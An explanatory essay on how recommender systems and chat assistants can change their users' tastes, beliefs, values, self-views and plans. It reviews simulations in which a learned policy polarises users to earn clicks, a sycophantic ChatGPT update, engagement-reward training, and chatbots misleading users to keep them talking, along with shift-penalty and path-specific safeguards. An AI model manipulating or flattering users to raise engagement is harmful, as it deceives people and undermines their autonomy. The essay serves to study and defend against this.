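# Preference vectors in recommenders, beliefs and values in conversation: modelling how AI systems change their users

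## Why recommenders and chat assistants may gain from changing their users

A recommender chooses which items to show a user, such as videos on a home page, articles in a news feed or products in a shop's "you might also like" row. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, writes replies to whatever the user types. Companies tune both partly on how people react to them, and people's reactions depend on what they like, believe and want. A system can therefore earn better reactions by serving people as they are or by changing them so that they are easier to please. Researchers first studied the second possibility in recommenders, for which they can offer some safeguards. Chat assistants raise the same worry, and they can change people more deeply than a row of videos can.

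### Slates, policies and clicks

A recommender works in a loop. It shows the user a slate (a short list of items), the user picks one, and the system adds the slate and the pick to its records. The recommender's policy is its rule for choosing the next slate based on those records. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), the user's tastes can also change between slates, partly because of what the previous slate contained.

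Companies usually judge a policy by engagement: clicks, likes, time spent. The simplest training aims at the next click, so that the policy always shows whatever is most likely to win a pick right now. The alternative is reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that adjust a policy to raise its total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, list the usual ingredients:

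- a state, typically a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations
- an action, which is the item or items to show
- a reward, such as a click
- a transition rule, which gives the chance of each possible next state
- a discount factor, written γ, which sets how much future rewards count

A click t steps from now is weighted by γ^t, so only the immediate click counts when γ is 0, and distant clicks count almost in full when γ is near 1.

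A recommender trained to maximise the next click will fill a feed with clickbait, headlines that attract clicks and then disappoint. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), this was one of the original reasons platforms such as YouTube and Meta looked at long-term measures and stronger reinforcement learning. But a policy trained for long-term results can also get more reward by changing the user through its recommendations.

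### How changing a user can pay

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this in a small simulation of political news. One of their simulated users clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4, and on centrist or right-wing articles with probability 0.1. The recommender shows the user 30 articles, one at a time. If it shows only left-wing articles and the user's click probabilities stay the same, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12.

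But right-wing articles push these users further left, which raises their chance of clicking on a left-wing article, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Suppose for simplicity that ten right-wing articles are enough to reach that ceiling. Those ten get about 1 click in total, and the remaining 20 recommendations, all left-wing, get 20 × 0.75 = 15. The total is about 16 clicks, compared with 12 under the honest policy.

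Next-click training never produces this detour, because the left-wing article is more likely to be clicked at every step. Long-run training produces it only if the run is long enough and future clicks are weighted heavily enough. Over 18 recommendations, the detour yields slightly fewer clicks than going without it (7 against 7.2). Over 30 recommendations, it yields fewer discounted clicks when γ is 0.9 (about 2.9 against 3.8) but more when γ is 0.99 (13.3 against 10.4).

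The learner in the simulation did much the same thing without any help. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on five users of different politics. With the two left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out what they clicked on. It spent the second quarter mostly showing them right-wing articles, which they mostly ignored, and then gained clicks from the polarisation this had caused. It treated every user except the centrist in a similar way. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, in a form they describe as greatly simplified. The result is therefore evidence that a long-run learner will find and exploit such an effect where one exists, but it is little evidence of how often real users are susceptible to one.

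This learner had only a record of clicks, with no variable for political opinion, and nobody programmed it to polarise anyone. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains the general problem in terms of ends and means. A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The designers intended only the first means, but the score they specified rewards both.

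Recommenders may also gain from changing tastes that have nothing to do with politics. Carroll and colleagues explain that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others because more content may exist for them, or because a strong taste may produce more engagement than a weak one. For example, a reader who comes to prefer sensational news could click more than one who prefers dry reporting.

### Why next-click training is only a partial protection

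Training a recommender only for the next click may bring some clickbait, and it can still shift users' tastes. If the system keeps serving what someone picked yesterday, it narrows what they see today, and what they see affects what they come to like. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, long-run training pushed users' tastes strongly towards one point, and next-click training pushed them the same way, though much less. The long-run policy also earned more engagement (7.49 against 5.71 on their scale), so a company that looked only at engagement would have chosen the policy that changed users most. Carroll and colleagues designed this environment so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they say real settings need not all be like that.

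A second problem is that a company's development process can favour long-term results even when each model is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Each learner pursues short-term results, but the selection between them rewards long-term influence, because a learner looks better when its users have changed in ways that raise its score. In a simulated news recommender, this selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They tried rotating the learners between groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, which worked in their simplest tests but failed in the news simulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* extends the concern to ordinary commercial practice, where engineers retrain and retune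 short-term systems and keep whichever versions are most profitable.

### What is different about a chat assistant

A recommender picks from a catalogue that other people made, while a chat assistant composes its output and can write about one user's own situation. The assistant also receives far more information than clicks provide, because users tell it their reasons, worries and intentions in their own words. It can also receive feedback from users' occasional ratings and from whether they come back the next day.

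The training differs too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes highly scored responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Much of this depends on approval from paid annotators or users. The signals usually score one response at a time, so this training is closer to optimising a recommender for the next click than for the long run.

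In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. The resulting model was markedly sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A trial with a small number of users had looked good because those users liked the model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

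The natural response is to reward something longer-term, as recommender companies did in response to clickbait. Meta has already tried this to a small extent. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model partly on "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They chose this signal partly because it correlates with users coming back. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They trained a separate model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward. In a live test, the version that put most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, and a milder version received 9.7% more. The heavier weighting also reduced helpfulness more than the milder one did, and weighting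 hearts too heavily could lead a model to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

The replies became more bubbly, which alone could explain the extra hearts, so this evidence doesn't show that Meta's users changed. But the reward now favours the kinds of replies that correlate with people returning, and if some replies bring people back by changing what they think, nothing in training discourages them.

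*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models a case of this kind for chatbots that offer emotional support. A user is in a bad emotional state with probability p, and talks to the chatbot only if they think the probability is above some threshold x, which is higher for more sceptical users. If p is 0.3 and x is 0.6, users left to themselves never talk to the chatbot. But if the chatbot changes their beliefs by sometimes misleading them about how they are doing, they talk to it with probability p/x, or half the time. Their expected payoff is the same in both cases, so a check on their welfare would not detect the change in their beliefs.

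### Four things a conversation can change

Suppose a woman called Hanna has felt tired for weeks and asks an assistant whether she should try a magnesium supplement. OpenAI has said that more than 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness (The Spokesman-Review, *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*). The conversation could change Hanna's doubt about magnesium, her principles, her view of herself or an appointment she has made.

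A belief, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it, is the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and it typically disposes them to act as if it were true. People hold beliefs more or less firmly. Hanna, for example, doubts that magnesium will help and puts the chance at about 30%. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief switch, where someone reverses their position after reading an AI reply, from a belief shift, which is how far and in which direction they moved. If Hanna goes from 30% to 45%, she has shifted without switching, and a study that counted only reversals would miss this change.

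Shifts like that can add up. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who revise their confidence as probability theory prescribes, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead some of them to firm false beliefs. Simulated users who suspected the sycophancy and learned to discount the chatbot's claims formed such beliefs far less often, but some still did.

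A value is what a person considers worth wanting or doing. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, adds that values reach beyond particular objects and situations, serve as standards for judging actions, and are ordered by importance. Hanna cares about not depending on pills, and even more about not risking her health. By contrast, a liking for articles about supplements affects little beyond what she clicks on. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations changed how people judged violations of moral norms, and that the change lasted at least two weeks, although values are usually thought of as stable. The effect on how severely they wanted to punish those violations was less consistent.

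Hanna's self-conception is her view of what she is like, including her abilities, character and roles. She thinks she is basically healthy and doesn't fall for fads. A reply could influence this view directly, for example by telling her that she understands her body better than any doctor does. Replies like this may increase engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance were among the best predictors of a longer remaining conversation, and that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, were followed by more than twice as many further messages. These are correlations, and people already inclined to talk for hours may draw out more such messages.

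Last, Hanna plans to have a blood test in two weeks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that a plan is a commitment and more than a strong desire. People tend to stick to a plan without reconsidering it, and they arrange other decisions around it. So if Hanna cancels the test and orders three months of magnesium, she may keep taking it long after she has forgotten what convinced her.

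Researchers have built mainly two kinds of safeguard for recommenders. A shift penalty lowers a policy's reward as it moves users' tastes away from a reference course, while a path-specific objective gives no credit for reward gained by changing those tastes. Both require designers to decide which part of the user to protect, and for recommenders that part has been preferences. Hanna could finish her conversation with the same taste in articles, even though she had become more confident in magnesium, less wary of pills and sure that she knows better than her doctor, and had not booked a blood test. This raises the question of whether a safeguard designed for tastes can be adapted to protect against these other changes.

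## How recommender methods limit changes to preferences

Whether the shift penalty could also protect beliefs or plans depends on what it measures and what its designers have to assume. Carroll and colleagues use old interaction data to predict how a new policy would change users' preferences. They compare the predicted change with one they consider safe and train the policy to keep the two close. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed the path-specific objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).

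### A short vector inside an unknown state

Carroll and colleagues describe a user's tastes at each time step with a preference vector u, a list of d numbers. Each item has a vector x of the same length. An item's engagement value is the dot product u·x, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

Suppose a reader called Marek uses a news feed with two features, dry and sensational. His vector is (0.8, 0.3), so he much prefers dry reporting. A dry article has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and a sensational one (0.1, 0.9). The dry article is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 to him, and the sensational one 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35.

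Nobody can observe these values. A company knows only which slates it showed and which items the user picked, so it needs a choice model to connect picks with preferences. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, in which the chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(β u·x), where β sets how consistently people pick what they like best. If a slate contains both articles, Marek picks the dry one about 60% of the time when β is 1 and about 83% of the time when β is 4.

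The preference vector is one component of a larger user state, z, which contains everything relevant to the user's long-term behavior. z changes after each slate, and the preferences change with it. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a hidden Markov model, a system that moves between states an observer can't see and produces outputs the observer can (here, the user's picks). They never model z explicitly, list its variables or assume how many there are.

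The method is therefore low-dimensional only in what it penalises, a vector with d entries, where d can be small. The state behind that vector can be any size, and could include a mood, a memory or an entire worldview.

Because Carroll and colleagues leave the hidden state z unspecified, they assume that the choice model is known and learn only the state's dynamics. Algorithms exist that learn both a hidden state's dynamics and its link to observations. But the best-known one, Baum–Welch, needs the number of dimensions in advance and, as they describe it, assumes that the state changes linearly. They expect neither condition to hold for people. Their assumption is still weaker than the ones Krueger and colleagues or Kasirzadeh and Evans made, since both teams wrote the whole rule of preference change into their simulations.

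Even with a known choice model, preferences may not be identifiable, because different guesses about a user's preferences can imply the same picks. An unknown β adds to the problem, because doubling every number in u and halving β doesn't change the probability of any pick. The logit formula also needs a list of options, which an open conversation doesn't provide.

### Learning how tastes move from slates and picks

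To learn the dynamics, Carroll and colleagues train a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chat assistants, on records of slates and picks. Given a user's history so far, the network outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each possible preference vector. The choice model then converts this belief into a prediction:

P(next pick) = Σ over all u of P(pick, given u and the slate) × P(u, given the history)

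Training adjusts the network so that this formula gives a high probability to the items users picked. The training examples never include users' true preferences. The network has to infer them from the history because it can predict choices only by first estimating preferences.

Suppose the records show that readers like Marek pick sensational articles increasingly often after seeing slates full of them. A network that fits those records has to output beliefs about the readers' preferences that shift towards sensational news after such slates. The network has then learned something about how preferences change, although nobody wrote a rule for it.

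A company can use the trained network to forecast what a policy would do to its users before deploying it. For one user, the forecast works like this:

1. Give the network the user's real history and take its belief about their next preferences.
2. Let the new policy choose a slate.
3. Draw a pick at random, using the probabilities that the belief and the choice model imply for that slate.
4. Add the simulated slate and pick to the history, and repeat until the forecast reaches the date of interest.

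Averaging over many such runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences, and doing this for every user gives the overall trend.

A forecast that starts today can miss changes that have already happened. If the old policy has turned Marek towards sensational news, the forecast will use that taste as its baseline. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The other starts from that estimate and predicts how the user's preferences would have developed if a different policy had served them from the beginning. In their tests, these predictions were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts, partly because the estimate recovers only the initial preferences and loses the rest of z.

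A new policy will also create histories unlike any in the records, and the network has to generalise to them. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have used enough different policies for their data to cover such cases.

### Two safe shifts and the distance D

A forecast that Marek will come to prefer sensational news doesn't settle whether this would be bad for him. People's tastes change all the time. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They name some safe shifts, which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They propose two:

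- **Initial preferences.** The baseline is that the user's tastes stay as they were at the start. They call this proposal very crude.
- **Natural preference shifts.** Ideally, the baseline would be how the user's tastes would develop if they could look through all the content themselves and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect data on such a user. Carroll and colleagues substitute a random recommender, whose slates simply reflect the whole catalogue, and take the preferences that a user would develop with it.

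(A chat assistant has no obvious counterpart to a random slate.)

They then need a measure of how far the preferences under a policy depart from the safe ones. Write uₜ for the user's preferences under the policy at step t, vₜ for the safe preferences at the same step, and xₜ for the item the user picks. The distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

where E stands for the average over the items that the user might pick. Each step compares what an item is worth to the user as the policy has shaped them with what the same item would have been worth to them under the safe shift.

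Suppose some weeks of sensational slates have moved Marek from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.9), and he now picks the sensational article. With his initial preferences as the safe shift, this step comes to:

- value to Marek now: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84
- value under his initial preferences: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35
- contribution to D: 0.84 − 0.35 = 0.49

D measures how much more a policy's items are worth because of the shift in preferences, and is a poor measure of how far the person's tastes have moved. Unlike a mathematical distance, it can be negative. If Marek has the same changed tastes but picks the dry article, the step contributes 0.36 − 0.75 = −0.39. An article with the vector (0.6, 0.5) contributes 0, since it's worth 0.63 under both sets of preferences. In principle, someone's tastes could change a great deal while D stayed at zero. Carroll and colleagues note that designers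 could easily substitute another measure.

The training objective is total engagement minus a multiple of D for each safe shift. If a and b are the two multiples, u₀ stands for the initial preferences and r for the preferences under a random recommender, the score for one step is

x·u − a(x·u − x·u₀) − b(x·u − x·r) = (1 − a − b) x·u + a x·u₀ + b x·r

As long as a + b is less than 1, penalising D amounts to giving a bonus for items that the user would also have valued without the shift. In the experiment, Carroll and colleagues weight the three terms equally, which corresponds to a = b = 1/3. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds D to the reward where the formula subtracts it, which looks like a slip.)

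This can change which item the policy should serve. Suppose a random recommender would have left Marek's preferences at (0.7, 0.4). On his current preferences alone, the sensational article scores 0.84 and the dry one 0.36. With all three terms, the sensational article scores 0.84 + 0.35 + 0.43 = 1.62, and the dry one scores 0.36 + 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.78. The penalised score therefore favours offering Marek dry news even after he has lost interest in it.

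That is desirable if the recommender steered him away from his old tastes. But he may have come to like the sensational paper for good reasons that a random recommender would never have given him, and the formula treats both cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation: their list of safe shifts is bound to be incomplete, so the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

### What the penalty did in simulation

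Carroll and colleagues simulated every user so that they could check estimated preferences against true ones. They set d to 2 and gave all preference and item vectors a length of 1, which makes each vector a direction on a circle. Engagement is therefore the cosine of the angle between the user's direction and the item's: 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They divided the circle into 36 bins. At each step the policy chooses one of six slates, each a mix of content centred on a different direction.

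The simulated users start with preferences around 130°. They expect future slates to exaggerate whatever is common in the current one, so a 60:40 mix of two types leads them to expect about 77:23. They then drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, though they also give weight to what they like now. How consistently users choose depends on β, which varies around the circle and has peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Most users drift towards 80° under a random recommender, but long-run training drives them towards 270°, where users choose most consistently and so yield the most engagement.

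The network learned from the kind of data a company would have. The dataset contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. In half of them, a policy chose a random slate, mostly of one type of content, at every step. In the other half, a policy showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. The random recommender shows the same even mix, so the training data contained plenty of examples close to the baseline. A commercial platform has little reason to show people random content, so its data would probably contain far fewer such examples.

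On the test data, the network predicted the next preferences almost as well as exact inference with the true dynamics, the best possible method. It still worked when the choice model's β was somewhat wrong, though its estimates got worse as the error grew. A wrong choice model also predicted users' picks less well, so a company could detect the problem from the picks it observes.

For the main comparison, Carroll and colleagues first used oracle training, in which the policy learns directly from the simulated users with their true dynamics. The table gives totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs. Rounding can make the sums differ from the other columns by a few hundredths.

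| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next-click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Judged by users' original preferences, the items chosen by the unpenalised long-run policy had a total value of about zero. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, while the summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to the two safe shifts. Few companies would consider that loss of engagement slight, although Carroll and colleagues describe it that way.

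The penalised policy was trained on the summed score, so the rise in that score shows that the optimisation worked. We can conclude that the users were better off only if we also trust that the two shifts treated as safe really are safe.

D can also be negative. For the penalised long-run policy, D relative to the initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. It would be 0 if users' tastes hadn't moved, so their tastes did move, and the policy kept serving items that suited their old tastes slightly better than their new ones. For the unpenalised policy, the same calculation gives 7.57.

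Oddly, the penalty raised engagement from 5.71 to 6.20 in next-click training. A short-sighted policy pursues the penalised objective one step at a time, and Carroll and colleagues describe the result as somewhat arbitrary.

A real company wouldn't know its users' true dynamics, and it shouldn't train a manipulative policy on live users to find out. So Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with the learned network in place of the users. Under the true dynamics, the penalised policy scored 15.52, only slightly below the 16.05 it scored after oracle training. The unpenalised policy trained with the network scored 3.36.

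The network was less reliable for evaluating policies. It estimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Most of the error came from the random-recommender baseline, which the network estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The network still ranked the penalised policies well above the unpenalised ones, which is the comparison that matters most. But a company that relied on the estimate would have thought its unpenalised policy much safer than it was.

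Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from real use. They expect real people's preferences to change partly because of what those people believe about the world, whereas the simulated users had beliefs only about what the feed would contain. Capturing this might take much more data, with greater variety. They also say the vector u only accounts for what a person would choose at a given moment, which may differ from what that person prefers in the long run.

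### Has anyone tried it on real people?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the full method on real users. Theoretical work has continued with *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), which analyses the interaction as a dynamical system, and *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), which studies how to limit harm when tastes respond to recommendations. Several experiments with real people bear on parts of the method, but they measured beliefs and political attitudes rather than liking for types of content.

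Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured an induced shift against a baseline in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. A chronological feed is a reasonable substitute for a random recommender, since neither selects posts by predicted engagement. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result from X may not hold elsewhere.

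Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes an experiment in which 9,386 people used a browser extension that altered their feeds on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned them to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms. As the title indicates, polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. That is a better result than the 30% loss in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable because the challenge tested new ways of ranking posts, while the simulation tested a penalty on a learned model of each user.

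*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports an experiment in which small changes to how a feed samples and ranks posts substantially affected what participants believed. Personalised ranking by engagement tended to produce less accurate beliefs and less consensus, although users liked it. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (University of Copenhagen) adds that an "intelligence" algorithm made people's factual judgments more accurate than engagement-based or random ranking.

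If a feed can leave people better informed than random posts would, a method that penalizes departures from a random recommender's outcome would penalize that improvement. The experiment concerned factual judgments, which have right answers. With tastes, it would be much harder to say which departures were improvements.

### Giving no credit for changed preferences

Farquhar and colleagues start from the premise that it would be hard to write down which preferences a user ought to have. They would rather build a system with no incentive to influence preferences than one with an incentive to produce the right ones. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning that it's hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily lead to bad outcomes. A user's preferences are one example. Another is the market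 price of an asset, where the designers may know what they want but the law may forbid a trading system to pursue it.

The method uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a news feed, an article can lead to clicks by two paths. The reader may click on it because it suits them, or it may change what they like, which leads to more clicks later. Farquhar and colleagues adopt a definition under which a system can have an incentive to control the reader's preferences only if a path runs from the system's action, through those preferences, to its reward.

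A path-specific objective removes this path from the reward calculation. Ordinary training scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the delicate state that follows the action. The path-specific objective instead uses U(a, Z(ā)), where Z(ā) is the delicate state that would have followed some default action ā. The action's effects on reward through other paths still count.

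Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The robot can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short way. Ordinary training teaches it to do so, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective calculates rewards as if the person were still blocking the short way. The short way then earns nothing even after a push, so the robot takes the long way and earns 1.

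If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the robot does take the short way, because it plans from the new situation, in which the path is clear. A recommender that worked like this would adapt to users whose tastes had changed on their own, or even as an accidental result of its recommendations. A penalty based on initial preferences would keep pulling its recommendations back towards what users liked at the start.

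The designers still have to decide what the delicate state would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of setting this reference state:

- With a **policy baseline**, they simulate a trustworthy default policy and use the state that it would lead to. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- With a **state baseline**, they write down a rule for how the state tends to develop naturally. This works if they know enough about it to write the rule.
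- With a **fixed state**, they hold the state at a recorded value, such as the initial one. This works if they can measure it and expect it to change little.

In every case, the reference state must not depend on the action under evaluation, or the incentive to change preferences returns. The reference state is also hypothetical, so nobody can observe what Marek would click on next week if today's article had reached him but left his tastes unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't in general identify the path-specific effect over more than one time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

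### The 10-by-10 test

For a more realistic trial, Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. The users' preferences form a 10-by-10 table of the chances that each type of user clicks on each type of article. Farquhar and colleagues treated this table as delicate, but not loyalty, meaning how often each type of user comes back, because there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

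In this simulation, users who click on an article become more loyal, and all users become more interested in whatever types of article the system shows them. The path-specific versions changed the score that decides which learners the simulation copies. They calculated how each learner would have done if the table had followed a reference course:

- for the policy baseline, the course it would take if articles were random
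- for the state baseline, a course on which each type of user slowly becomes fonder of their favourite type of article
- for the fixed state, no change from the initial table

All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing slightly better than the others. Accuracy didn't fall noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But none of the versions stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose every article at random caused some, since exposure makes these simulated users more interested in what they see. Accurate recommendations increase the drift because they repeatedly show people their favourite topics.

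The test also helps explain the effects of rotating learners between groups of users, a remedy that Krueger and colleagues had tried. Rotation slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but later increased it because the learners ended up more accurate.

### When removing the incentive is enough

A recommender with no incentive to change preferences can still change them as a side effect, so Farquhar and colleagues require a delicate state to be *stable* before they consider their method safe. A state is stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it, so that only deliberate action poses much of a threat. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even hammer it. Removing the incentive therefore protects a stable state but would do little for one that side effects could easily harm.

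Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. They also describe how this could fail, if the articles that someone finds most interesting, given their current views, are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender designed only to interest that person would then radicalise them, even with no incentive to do so. One such case is enough to show that a state is unstable, but stability is much harder to establish, and they call it an empirical matter and a matter of degree.

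Some evidence suggests that people's tastes change even when nobody is trying to change them. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers read comics from five series and rate their enjoyment from 1 to 9. Some participants followed one of two fixed sequences, which contained each series equally often but in a different order. Neither sequence responded to the ratings, so no algorithm could have been steering participants. Within half an hour, the average rating for one series differed by 0.57 points between the sequences (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). Liu and colleagues chose comics partly because most people have no strong preferences about them, so tastes in other areas, such as music, might change less.

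A half-point difference in enjoyment is hardly harmful, so this doesn't show instability in the sense that matters to Farquhar and colleagues. The experiment on X is more worrying because it concerns the kind of belief they thought might be stable. It doesn't show whether X's algorithm had learned to exploit the political shift or whether the shift was a side effect of showing people engaging posts. If it was a side effect, a path-specific objective wouldn't have prevented it.

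*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's preferences can change. It groups the shift penalty with the path-specific objective, as methods that judge a system's actions by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This description fits the path-specific objective better, because the penalised objective in the 2022 experiment still gave a third of its weight to the user's current preferences.

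Their first criticism of these methods is that they give up on a system ever helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached without it. The second is that they can still reward unwanted influence. Their example is Derek, who wants above all to be a poet. He won't pursue poetry without encouragement, and if he did become a poet, he would hate the life. Without the assistant, he would always want to be a poet, so an assistant that follows those preferences will encourage him at every step, even after he has become a poet and wishes he hadn't. The assistant gets no credit for changing what Derek wants, but it still does so by helping him towards his old ambition.

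## What a preference vector leaves out: beliefs, values, self-conceptions and plans

Neither recommender safeguard requires designers to know why users like what they like. That may be good enough for videos, but a chat assistant directly influences users' reasons. It gives people facts, stresses some considerations over others, tells them what they are like and suggests what to do next. Two people can leave such conversations with the same preference for very different reasons, and whether anything went wrong often depends on those reasons.

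### Four routes to the same preference

Hanna, who has felt tired for weeks, also wonders about iron tablets. Suppose she values them at the chance that they work multiplied by how much she values no longer feeling tired. She puts the chance at 0.2 and the value of no longer feeling tired at 10 on her own scale, so the tablets are worth 2 to her. They upset her stomach, and she would put up with that only for something worth more than 5, so she doesn't take them.

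Then she talks to an assistant, and a week later she is taking a tablet every morning. At least four kinds of conversation could have led to this.

The assistant may have convinced her that she is probably short of iron. Her estimate of that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the tablets are now worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her. Or it may have dwelt on everything she misses by being tired, until she valued relief at 30 instead of 10. Her probability estimate stays at 0.2, and the tablets are also worth 0.2 × 30 = 6.

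In another version, the assistant suggests a three-day trial, after which she feels slightly better. A cautious person would treat this as weak evidence. If good days are 1.5 times as likely when the tablets work as when they don't, the odds that the tablets work rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, a probability of about 0.27. But the assistant has also told her that she reads her own body unusually well, so she takes good days to be six times as likely if the tablets work. Her odds become 6:4, a probability of 0.6, and the valuation is 6 again.

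Finally, the assistant may have helped her draw up a three-month programme, with a tablet at breakfast and a charity run at the end. If she worked out what the tablets were worth to her, the answer would still be 2, but she doesn't, because she has already decided to follow the programme. Anyone who inferred her tastes from her choices would conclude that the tablets were worth more than 5 to her, say 6.

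| What changed | Chance | Worth | Valuation | What could show a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | |
| Belief | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | A blood test |
| Value | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | No test, only her own reflection |
| Self-conception | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | A record of how often her hunches about her body were right |
| Plan | 0.2 | 10 | 2, but her choices suggest 6 | Reopening the decision |

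If a preference vector has one entry for iron tablets, that entry rises from 2 to 6 in every case. The distance D used by Carroll and colleagues, measured from Hanna's initial preferences, therefore also grows by 4 in every case. A shift penalty would be the same whether an assistant correctly told her that she may be short of iron or played on her fear of missing out.

The routes also lead to different choices later. Suppose a sleep clinic has a 0.5 chance of curing her tiredness. At the start the clinic is worth 5 to her, and a new belief about iron needn't change that. But if relief is now worth 30 to her, the clinic is worth 15. A designer who knew only that her valuation of the tablets had changed to 6 couldn't predict whether she would value the clinic at 5 or 15.

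### Beliefs answer to evidence and to each other

Hanna's 0.2 rests on other beliefs. Say she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that she is short of iron, that the tablets would then cure her with probability 0.8, and that otherwise they would do nothing. That gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. An assistant that raises the 0.25 to 0.75 raises her estimate for the tablets to 0.6, and it can do so by talking about her diet without once mentioning tablets. Her other beliefs move as well. She now expects a low result from her blood test, and may wonder why her doctor never suggested one. (A full account of a person's beliefs can take far more numbers than a list of tastes.)

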